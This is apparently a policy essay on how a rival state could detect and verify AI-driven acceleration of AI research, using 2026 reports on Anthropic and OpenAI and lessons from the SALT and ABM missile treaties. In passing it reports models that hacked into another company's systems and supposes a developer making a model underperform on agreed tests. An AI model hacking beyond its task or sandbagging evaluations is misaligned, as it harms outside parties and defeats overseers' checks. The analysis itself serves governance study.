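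A shortage of computing power would lower the middle quantity in this calculation, because each more capable model would add less to research if it had to wait for experiments. The early evidence conflicts. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but ran out of them after a few thousand dollars a run, much sooner than human engineers did. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company short of chips would be unlikely to give agents so much computing power unless it expected them to be worth more than the experiments it could have run instead.

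The chips used for training could also become a bottleneck, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much past progress depended on ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give a partial answer, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and would look for methods that suit small ones if the supply of chips were fixed.

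In the same month, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) gave a more alarmed assessment in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concluding from preliminary evidence that a software-only explosion is possible. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If AI systems did all the research and nothing else slowed them, such returns would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

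But other obstacles may well slow a takeoff. Chan and colleagues list four: ideas that become harder to find, limits on computing and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They call the evidence on computing mixed, largely because of Whitfill and Wu's two answers, and the tenfold figure assumes that computing never becomes a constraint. They also accept that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but they rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers do not confirm it independently.

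### Forecasts, and what a rival should expect

Forecasts of when full automation will arrive have shifted quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks two milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed little.

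In November the group's members all forecast that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes the November forecast to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

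Others disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below half. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. Experienced forecasters can shift their dates by a year or more in response to one outside estimate, so a defence ministry should plan for a wide range.

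The speed of a jump after that date depends on the elasticity. The next table is again about state A, which has twice as many chips as B and improves its algorithms threefold a year. If B's research runs $s$ times as fast as A's, B's algorithms improve by a factor of $3^s$ a year, and B catches up with A after $\ln 2 / \big((s-1)\ln 3\big)$ years.

| How far labour can replace computing | B's pace on its existing chips | B draws level after |
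|---|---|---|
| Not at all (elasticity near 0) | at most about 2 times | 7 to 8 months |
| As in manufacturing (about 0.7) | up to 6 times | under 7 weeks |
| Without limit (1 or more) | 10 times, on Chan and colleagues' figures | under 4 weeks |

The figure of 2 in the first row comes from moving chips from customers to research. A company that splits its computing evenly between the two could double its research computing by cutting off all its customers, but only once. To go faster, it would need new chips. The table assumes that B reaches each pace on the first day and that ideas don't get harder to find, so the true times would be longer. For example, Chan and colleagues' tenfold pace arrives about a year and a half after full automation.

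Even so, the sceptics' case should not reassure A much. Epoch AI used the manufacturing figure to argue against a software-only explosion. A sixfold speed-up is far from explosive, but it would still let B overtake A within weeks without any new chips. After a year at that pace, B's lead on Ho and colleagues' capability scale would be about three-quarters of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The number of B's chips would limit the speed of its jump only if the elasticity were close to zero, and the evidence for such a low value is Whitfill and Wu's least reliable estimate.

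AI companies could gather more evidence by running experiments internally. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, then comparing their progress. A cheaper version would vary the number of AI agents instead of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run their own randomised trials.

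The elasticity depends mainly on how AI research works and only partly on who is doing it, so A could measure it in its own companies and apply the result to B. This would not require B's cooperation, so A would have no foreign declarations to verify and no secrets to trade. The result might not last, because B's agents could find a way of working that needs fewer experiments. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited stretch of progress can neither confirm nor rule out a later explosion.

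## What outsiders could see of automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

State A can estimate at home how far thinking can replace computing, but it would still have to find out whether B's research had sped up. Events in 2026 suggest that this is hard. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that AI was doing a growing part of their research, and in November METR's reviewers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But IFP noted that in August Epoch AI's independent benchmarking still showed no recent speed-up, so a foreign analyst who trusted only independent measurements would have missed the change.

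### What the companies reported

In September Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic went through internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of it had reached AL5.

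A rival would want to convert that 26% into a speed but can't do so from the index. If it is a share of working time, Claude does its part instantly, and people take as long as before on the rest, then research takes 74% of the time it used to and runs 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the CSET workshop report, describes this pattern as Amdahl's law, under which the parts that nobody can automate limit the speed of the whole. The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller if Claude leads tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

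The measurement is also uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to grade AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, the company's AI agents together worked more hours than its staff for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply, so human attention rather than computing may have limited their work.

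OpenAI announced a milestone rather than an index in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) added that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. Outsiders can't check when OpenAI passed such a milestone, and the announcement gives no rate of progress. OpenAI's July figure for the growth in its coding agents' share of research computing was more useful to a rival, because satellites could not have detected that change.

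### What independent tests picked up

If AI progress speeds up, the line through the leading models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index should bend upwards. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers such a bend the clearest signal an outsider could get. When he reviewed the public evidence in the spring, he was wary of reading much into a single high result, since an unusually large training run might explain it.

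Ho and colleagues' simulations suggested that benchmark scores would usually reveal a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. The reviewers date Anthropic's speed-up from October 2025, but Epoch's index still showed no acceleration ten months later.

Outsiders' view was limited partly because they couldn't run, and so couldn't test, unreleased models. Anthropic had three, which the reviewers call Models 2, 3 and 4. It finished training the first in July and the last in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models made that argument much harder to sustain and raised the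 estimated speed-up from 1.7 times, the figure in an Anthropic system card, to 1.9 times.

Pooling companies made a bigger difference. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone, but only 1.4 times when the reviewers included models from all developers. The reviewers suggest that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. A speed-up of 1.4 times is much harder to distinguish from noise than a doubling. A rival that fears one laboratory should follow that laboratory's models separately and expect to have very few data points.

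The other well-known public measure, METR's time horizon, reached the limit of what it could measure. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR evaluated the model in March and added it to its public chart on 8 May. After that, a better model could hardly score higher until METR had written harder tasks.

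One independent study tested research ability directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The work was unpublished, so the agents couldn't recall the answers. They did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

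This is good evidence that the agents could not yet replace a research team, but two cases can't show how much faster a team works with agents' help. AI could fail at whole projects and still double a company's pace if it took over enough of the coding and debugging. The test also covered only older models. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in the month that Kirgis and colleagues published the test, and had still not released the model in November.

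### METR inside Anthropic

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's pace comes from a review that needed the company's permission. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

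METR's central figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at up to 12 times. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

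METR was much more confident about what had *not* caused the speed-up, which was faster growth in training computing. With Ho and colleagues' formula we can work out roughly what follows from that. If training runs grow 4.5 times a year, computing adds 0.168 × ln 4.5, or about 0.253 points, to the leading score each year, while algorithms and data add 0.297. Together they add 0.550. For the total to grow 1.9 times as fast while the contribution of computing stays the same, the contribution of algorithms and data has to grow by a factor of

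$$\frac{1.9 \times 0.550 - 0.253}{0.297} \approx 2.7.$$

On the same figures, if state B had half of A's chips but improved its algorithms 2.7 times as fast, it would catch up with A in just under three months. The calculation mixes estimates from different sources, and Anthropic's speed-up presumably grew gradually. But METR's report appeared about a year after the speed-up began, so a rival in A's position could have fallen behind well before it had independent confirmation.

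Anthropic published its own reports sooner but disclosed less in them than it knew. In August its public risk report put the gain from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a gain above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's public statement was probably defensible word for word, and a government could draft a declaration to a rival that was defensible in the same way.

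A foreign government could not check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster. I think he is right about the risk, and the removal is a clear case of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The single figure of 1.9 reveals very little, but outsiders have to take it on trust. The evidence behind it might persuade a suspicious rival, but the rival could then use that evidence to catch up.

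The table shows how long news of each development took to reach the public.

| What happened | When | Public from | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' hours pass staff hours at Anthropic | March 2026 | August or later | at least 5 months |
| METR evaluates Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 8 May | about 2 months |
| Anthropic finishes training Model 2 | July 2026 | 5 November | over 3 months |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | August 2026 | 17 September | 2 to 7 weeks |
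| Anthropic's progress begins to speed up | about October 2025 | 5 November 2026, from METR | about a year |

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has promised to publish its index regularly and to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. That could cut the delays to weeks, but outsiders would still have to trust the company and the evaluators it chooses.

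### Buildings, power and chips

A foreign government can observe some of the inputs to AI research without waiting for a company to publish. Satellites can photograph a new data centre while its foundations are being poured, and a large site also needs a grid connection or its own power plant. Chip orders on that scale go to a handful of suppliers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) compares AI research with the weapons programmes that intelligence agencies are used to looking for, and points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

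These signs appear early, but they are not specific to automated research. A company builds the same data centre whether it expects more customers or wants more research agents. If it moves existing chips from customers to research, it needs no new buildings or chips. Electricity demand need not change much either, because the chips were already running, and research agents and customers' chatbots both use them for inference. The load might become steadier, since agents run through the night, but a rival would need hourly readings from individual sites to notice. If the company already fills quiet hours with experiments, the load might not change.

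METR's finding on training computing suggests that 2026 was a case of this kind. Anthropic's training runs were growing no faster than before, so an outsider watching their size would have seen the old trend continue while the company's pace of progress roughly doubled. The finding doesn't rule out a surge in computing for experiments, but METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up suggests that hardware was not the main cause.

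### Customers and releases

A company that diverted enough chips to research would have less computing for its customers, who might face tighter usage limits, longer waits or higher prices. The company might also hold back its best model, which is expensive to serve and useful to competitors. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Ten mentioned that customers and research compete for limited computing. One said that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries.

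Ten also noted that AI companies face the opposite pressure, because they depend on investors who want growing revenue. Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR's report came out. A company in that position would be reluctant to turn customers away, so visible rationing might be a sign that it valued the research very highly.

But rationing can also result from a product becoming popular, and a company can divert chips to research without rationing. Suppose a company splits its chips evenly between research and customers, then moves half of the customers' share to research. It now has to serve the same customers with half the chips. The price of a given level of performance has been falling fast enough to halve in about four to five months. Cheaper hardware and competition account for some of that decline, so efficiency gains alone would take somewhat longer to make up for the lost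 chips. A company that moved its chips gradually could hide the change within its ordinary efficiency gains, and outsiders might notice only that its sales were growing a little more slowly than expected.

A delayed release is just as ambiguous. From outside, a pause for safety looks much like a decision to keep a model for research, because no product appears in either case. In 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some training after its models had hacked into another company's systems. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues also expected companies to keep a large model to themselves and sell smaller models distilled from it. New products would then arrive on schedule while the gap between the internal and public models widened. Toner and colleagues recommend asking companies to disclose that gap, which a rival state has no good way to measure otherwise.

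The price of renting chips is harder for one company to control. Todd reasons that if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, each chip does more valuable work and rents should rise. In the spring he thought they might be rising. Growing customer demand also raises rents, so they can only support other evidence.

Hiring is another possible sign. At Anthropic the share of technical hires who were junior fell from 27% to 9%, as one would expect if AI were taking over routine engineering. Toner and colleagues warn that changes in hiring come late, because a company can sideline its staff well before it changes whom it hires.

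### Small experiments and large ones

How much of this matters depends on how many chips AI research needs. Scher reports a 2025 study by Barnett of the computing used to develop the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. About half had needed less than around 10²¹ operations in total, which eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could complete in three to four days.

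Eight H100s with their cooling draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. The satellite searches that Koopmanschap and Barten describe become reliable at around 10 megawatts, more than a thousand times as much. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. A hidden laboratory with 1,000 H100s could run 125 eight-GPU experiments at once on a tenth of the power at which satellite searches become reliable.

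However, finding a good idea takes more than one experiment, so the figure for a single innovation understates what a whole research programme needs. Automated research also requires chips to run the agents, so a laboratory that hid only enough hardware for small experiments would have few agents to design the experiments.

The other half of Barnett's innovations took more computing and probably include some of the most valuable ones, since a small test can miss the value of the scale-dependent innovations that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Scher adds that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A hidden team could collect promising ideas for months, but it would need a much larger cluster to find out which of them improve a leading model. Outsiders would have the best chance of noticing a covert project at that point, but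 if the team used a declared data centre, they would see only a building they already knew about.

### Which stages of a takeoff would show

Outsiders could also see more of a takeoff if a shortage of computing power slows automated research. If each gain requires more large experiments, a country has to take chips from its customers or acquire new ones, and both leave traces. The fastest stage of a takeoff leaves the fewest traces if agents can make do with the chips they have.

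| Stage | If a shortage of computing holds research back | If agents can get round the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take over coding and routine experiments | company reports, weeks to months late | the same |
| The developer moves chips to research | possible rationing, higher prices and delayed releases | perhaps no need to move many |
| Research runs several times faster | new data centres and chip orders, visible well in advance | no physical sign; inside access or human sources needed |
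| Much better models come into use | public tests, if the developer releases them | the same, but with a larger jump |

The intermediate case belongs in the right-hand column for practical purposes, because with the elasticity that economists find in manufacturing, a developer could still speed up as much as sixfold without new chips. Satellites would therefore give good warning mainly of a slow takeoff, when a rival needs it least. Toner and colleagues think an enormous acceleration could stay hidden inside AI companies until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them.

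METR looked for obstacles that might slow Anthropic within the next twelve months and found no convincing evidence of any in computing for experiments, training computing, data or algorithms. This is some reason to expect the right-hand column, but a weak one, because METR's view of the obstacles changed several times during the review and it expressed little confidence in the conclusion.

People inside the companies gave an earlier warning than the instruments did. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that claimed, among other things, that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. IFP points out that the letter gave no specific justification for this claim, but a foreign intelligence service could have followed up with the signatories. Scher suggests that agencies could also watch hiring and payments for rented chips. A secret state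 laboratory would be much harder to monitor than Anthropic or OpenAI. It would have no customers or investors to satisfy, and its researchers would be unlikely to sign an open letter.

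## Missile treaties that limited numbers and tried to limit improvement

A government that fears better algorithms more than extra chips needs a qualitative limit, which restricts how much a technology may improve rather than how many units a state may hold. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to write such limits for missiles. Counting was easy because satellites could photograph silos and submarines. Limiting what engineers could do to the missiles inside was harder, and it occupied the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) for most of the 1970s.

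### Launchers frozen, warheads free

In the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised that for five years they would not start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and they capped the launchers on submarines. An official Department of Defense history gives the ICBM ceilings as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower number because it was ahead in technology. In particular, it had multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The agreement did not limit MIRVs or warheads.

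Before MIRVs, America's 1,054 ICBMs carried one warhead each. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, which reproduces SALT II and its annexes, shows how that changed. In 1979 there were still 1,054 launchers, but 550 of them held Minuteman III missiles with up to three warheads each, so the force could carry

$$504 + 550 \times 3 = 2{,}154$$

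warheads. The Soviet Union started later and gained more. In 1979 it declared 608 ICBM launchers with MIRVs. It had tested the missiles in question with up to four, six or ten warheads, depending on the type, so those 608 launchers could account for anything from 2,432 to 6,080 warheads.

Submarine missiles further widened the gap between launchers and warheads. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) cites a letter of June 1972 in which Alexander Haig, Henry Kissinger's deputy, put the American total at about 5,900 warheads on 1,710 missiles, against 3,700 Soviet warheads. That lead was temporary, as the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force.

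MIRVs also made striking first more tempting. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, a country with single-warhead missiles uses up two missiles for every one it destroys. With ten warheads on each missile, one missile can destroy five. In 1969 the American arms control agency warned that 400 large Soviet missiles might carry 3,200 accurate warheads by 1978, or about three for every American ICBM. This was a large shift in power of the kind Fearon describes, and it required no new launchers.

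### A test ban that neither side would accept

American officials knew how to verify a ban on MIRVs. A government paper released by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, concluded that nobody could adequately verify a ban on deployment alone without random inspections of warheads on deployed missiles, which the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse. Verification would instead have to rest on a ban on flight tests, which satellites and radar could monitor. The paper added that the ban would have to cover every missile with several reentry vehicles, even those that could not aim them separately, presumably because tests of one kind could disguise tests of the other.

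Gerard Smith, who headed the arms control agency and led the American delegation, proposed in 1969 to freeze launchers, MIRVs and missile defences together. He warned that limiting some weapons and leaving others open would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". President Nixon forbade him to present the plan. In April 1970 the two governments made these offers instead:

| Proposal | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
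|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | banned | allowed | banned | required |
| Soviet | allowed | banned | banned | none |

Each offer favored the side that made it. The United States had begun testing MIRVs in 1968 and had nearly finished, so its proposal would have let it keep manufacturing them while the Soviet Union could not test any. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up in testing, and the Americans would have had no way to check whether the finished weapons had been installed on missiles.

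The American offer was also insincere. Kieninger shows that Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs and added a demand for on-site inspection because they expected Moscow to refuse it. A presidential advisory committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. Raymond Garthoff, the delegation's executive secretary, told the makers of GBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that the delegation asked permission to add a production ban, which would have closed the loophole, and that Washington refused.

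Whether Moscow would have accepted a better offer is uncertain. Garthoff said in 1986 that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though the Americans had already tested MIRVs. Kissinger thought otherwise. In a later interview with the National Security Archive, Garthoff said more cautiously that Moscow had probably not made up its mind, because it never had to.

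He also explained why a test ban would have protected the two sides unequally. The Soviet Union had no tested MIRV to hide, so a ban on further tests would have given the Americans strong assurance, but the Soviet Union would have faced a rival that could deploy a proven weapon as soon as the agreement broke down. Starting the talks a year earlier might have avoided this problem, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, an American election and Nixon's policy review had delayed them.

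In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. By March 1973 he was warning in private of an "unbelievable strategic problem" if Soviet MIRVs remained unlimited. That May he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own, and Brezhnev rejected the idea. A state that leads in AI might make the same mistake, because it has little reason to limit improvement while it expects to stay ahead. If it waits until its rival begins to catch up, the rival will have little incentive to accept limits.

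### How SALT II tried to limit improvement

The negotiators of SALT II tried to fix this. Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, but the Senate never approved it, and Carter asked it to postpone the debate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still said they would observe the treaty's main limits.

Each country could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be a light one. A missile counted as new if it differed from those already tested in its number of stages or kind of propellant (liquid or solid), or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the mechanism that releases them, and any decoys. Engineers could adjust the permitted new type beyond the 5% limit during its first 25 test flights, or until deployment if that came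 sooner.

The treaty based its warhead rules on what each side had seen the other test. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more warheads than the most it had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979, and the new type could carry at most ten. If a country had ever tested a type with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if it carried a single warhead. The limit also covered release manoeuvres, because a country might otherwise have rehearsed releasing extra warheads without dropping any.

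These rules worked only if each side could follow the other's tests. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements, called telemetry, to the ground so that its designers can learn how it performed. A rival that intercepts the signals can work out the missile's weight and thrust. SALT II allowed each country to encrypt its telemetry, except where this would impede verification of the treaty. The treaty also banned interference with national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection.

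The limits would have reduced American planners' uncertainty about how far the Soviet force could grow by setting an upper limit, though a high one. Kieninger reports some intelligence projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. SALT II allowed 820 ICBM launchers with MIRVs. If each had carried ten warheads and the other 578 Soviet launchers one each, the total would have been about 8,800. The true ceiling was lower, because several Soviet types could not carry ten.

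The treaty's data exchange would also have shown how quickly each country was converting its force to MIRVs. Between November 1978 and June 1979, the Soviet total stayed at 1,398 ICBM launchers, while the number with MIRVs rose from 576 to 608. Declarations that count better weapons separately from older ones can therefore show how fast a force is improving, even when its total size stays the same.

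But the negotiators did not limit accuracy, which can matter more than a few extra per cent of length or weight when the target is a hardened silo. The treaty expressly allowed modernisation within its limits, so engineers could fit better guidance inside the same missile and keep improving anything else the rules did not cover.

### The dispute over the SS-25

The 5% rule also depended on agreement about the baseline. The Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its one new type, then began testing the SS-25 in 1983. It described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the SS-13, first flown in the 1960s. The Reagan administration called it a forbidden second new type because, by American estimates, its throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5%. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had miscalculated the SS-13's throw-weight.

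The administration made two further complaints. The first was that the SS-25's warhead was too light. SALT II required the warhead on an existing type of single-warhead missile with a targeting device to weigh at least half of the throw-weight, so that a country couldn't test a missile with one small warhead and later fit several. The second was that the Soviet Union had impeded verification by encrypting so much of its test telemetry. The treaty didn't list which measurements had to stay readable, so the country doing the testing could decide, at least at first, how much its rival needed to know.

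The joint commission set up to handle such disputes did not settle this one. In May 1986 Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits. The flight tests gave the Americans useful early warning by revealing the SS-25 before its deployment, but the Americans could not establish from them whether the missile broke the treaty.

### Where the ABM Treaty drew the line

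The negotiators of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 tried to stop some weapons before anyone had built them. The United States and the Soviet Union could each keep two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. Neither could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Both could still develop and test fixed land-based defences at agreed test ranges. The US ranges were White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific.

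Smith told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on "development" applied only once a component had left the laboratory and field testing had started on a prototype or "breadboard" model, a rough working version. He gave the difficulty of verifying laboratory work as an important reason for putting the line there. Each government had a reasonable chance of noticing the other's outdoor tests but could not see inside its laboratories.

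Statements published by the Federation of American Scientists show the two delegations checking that they agreed on one part of this ban. In May 1971 the Americans said that banning the development of mobile defences would rule out launchers and radars that were not fixed in place. In January 1972 they asked whether the Soviet side read it the same way, and in April the Soviet delegation replied that there was a "general common understanding". The drafting was more careful than in most treaties, but it did not prevent a dispute over technologies that did not yet exist.

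In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences that might include lasers in space. The ABM Treaty's ban on space-based systems seemed to limit such a programme to laboratory work. But on 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed research, testing and development of systems based on new physical concepts, and that "only deployment is foreclosed". A note to a memorandum by Nitze (1985), Reagan's arms control adviser, records his words. Harbour, in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, notes that this new interpretation would have given the United States more freedom in the early stages of the programme.

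The case for the broad reading rested on Agreed Statement D, an annex in which the two sides promised to discuss limits on any future defences "based on other physical principles". *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper in the CIA's files, argues that this annex would be unnecessary if the main articles already covered future technologies. The opposing reading was that the main articles covered all missile defences, whatever their technology, and that the annex only stopped the two sides from deploying new kinds at the permitted fixed sites until they had agreed on limits. That reading fits the treaty's purpose better, because negotiators who wanted to ban defences in space are unlikely to have exempted the only technologies likely to work there.

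The Soviet Union said the American programme would violate the treaty if carried out, and Smith said the new reading would gut it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. After European allies objected too, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that Washington still considered the broad reading justified but would follow the narrow one in practice. The line had held for thirteen years, but once the United States wanted to cross it, the Soviet Union had to rely on American policy as well as on the treaty. A year later, at the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev asked Reagan to confine the programme to laboratories for ten years, and the talks collapsed because Reagan refused.

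### Whether a large training run is a comparable test

American and Soviet negotiators could limit improvement where it required a test that the rival could observe. A nuclear explosion is such a test, but most biological research has no equivalent. In AI, a large training run seems the most natural candidate.

The best reason to compare full-scale training runs to missile flight tests is that developers cannot skip the runs. An improvement may begin in a small experiment, but a developer has to use it in a full-scale run on thousands of chips to get a better leading model. The run is in one respect harder to skip than a flight test, because it produces the model itself, while a missile that has never been tested may still work.

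A limit on large runs would affect the rate of progress. If two states each agreed to start no more than two a year, any improvement that needed such a run would take at least six months to complete a round of the loop, however fast the research agents worked. By Ord's argument, that would rule out the endless shortening of generations that produces a singularity. Each step could still be large, because agents could spend the six months collecting improvements for the next run.

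The main objection to comparing AI with missiles is that a rival can't see what a training run produces. A rival can detect a missile's launch, track it for thousands of kilometres and count its warheads by radar as it releases them. A training run takes place inside a building where the chips were already running. Even if a rival learned the date and size of a run, it would not know how capable the new model was.

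A version of SALT II's 5% rule shows how much the size of a run leaves out. On Ho and colleagues' figures, 5% more training computing adds

$$0.168 \times \ln 1.05 \approx 0.008$$

points to a model's capability score. Better algorithms and data add 0.297 points a year, so they achieve the same gain in about ten days. A rule that held every run to within 5% of the last one would leave most of the improvement free, much as SALT II left accuracy free.

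A training run is harder for a rival to observe than the flight test of a multiple-warhead missile (MIRV). It is more like a deployed MIRV, because the rival has to look inside to know what is there. In 1970 that required inspectors, whom the Soviet Union would not admit. Monitoring equipment on the chips might make a training run as observable as a flight test, but both states would have to agree to install it, while the United States could track Soviet missiles by radar without Soviet permission.

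Failing to detect a training run would also be worse for the rival than failing to detect a missile test. By June 1969 the United States had flown MIRVs on Minuteman missiles seven times and planned 21 more flights over the next year. It then needed years to fit them to hundreds of missiles. The Soviet Union could have failed to detect several of those flights and still had time to respond. By contrast, a developer can get a much better model from a single successful run and copy it onto chips it already owns within days. If the model is good at AI research, it can start work on its successor at once. A ban on new runs would also do nothing about a strong model that a developer had finished but not released, just as a ban on flight tests in 1970 would have done nothing about the MIRVs the Americans had already tested.

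States might protect their secrets with a rule like SALT II's on telemetry. A developer's full records of a run would show a rival how to repeat it, so the two sides could let developers keep those records secret, except for the data needed to check an agreed limit, such as the amount of computing used and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. The SS-25 dispute is a reason to list that data in advance and measure the starting point jointly. Even then, a developer could try to make the model underperform on the tests.

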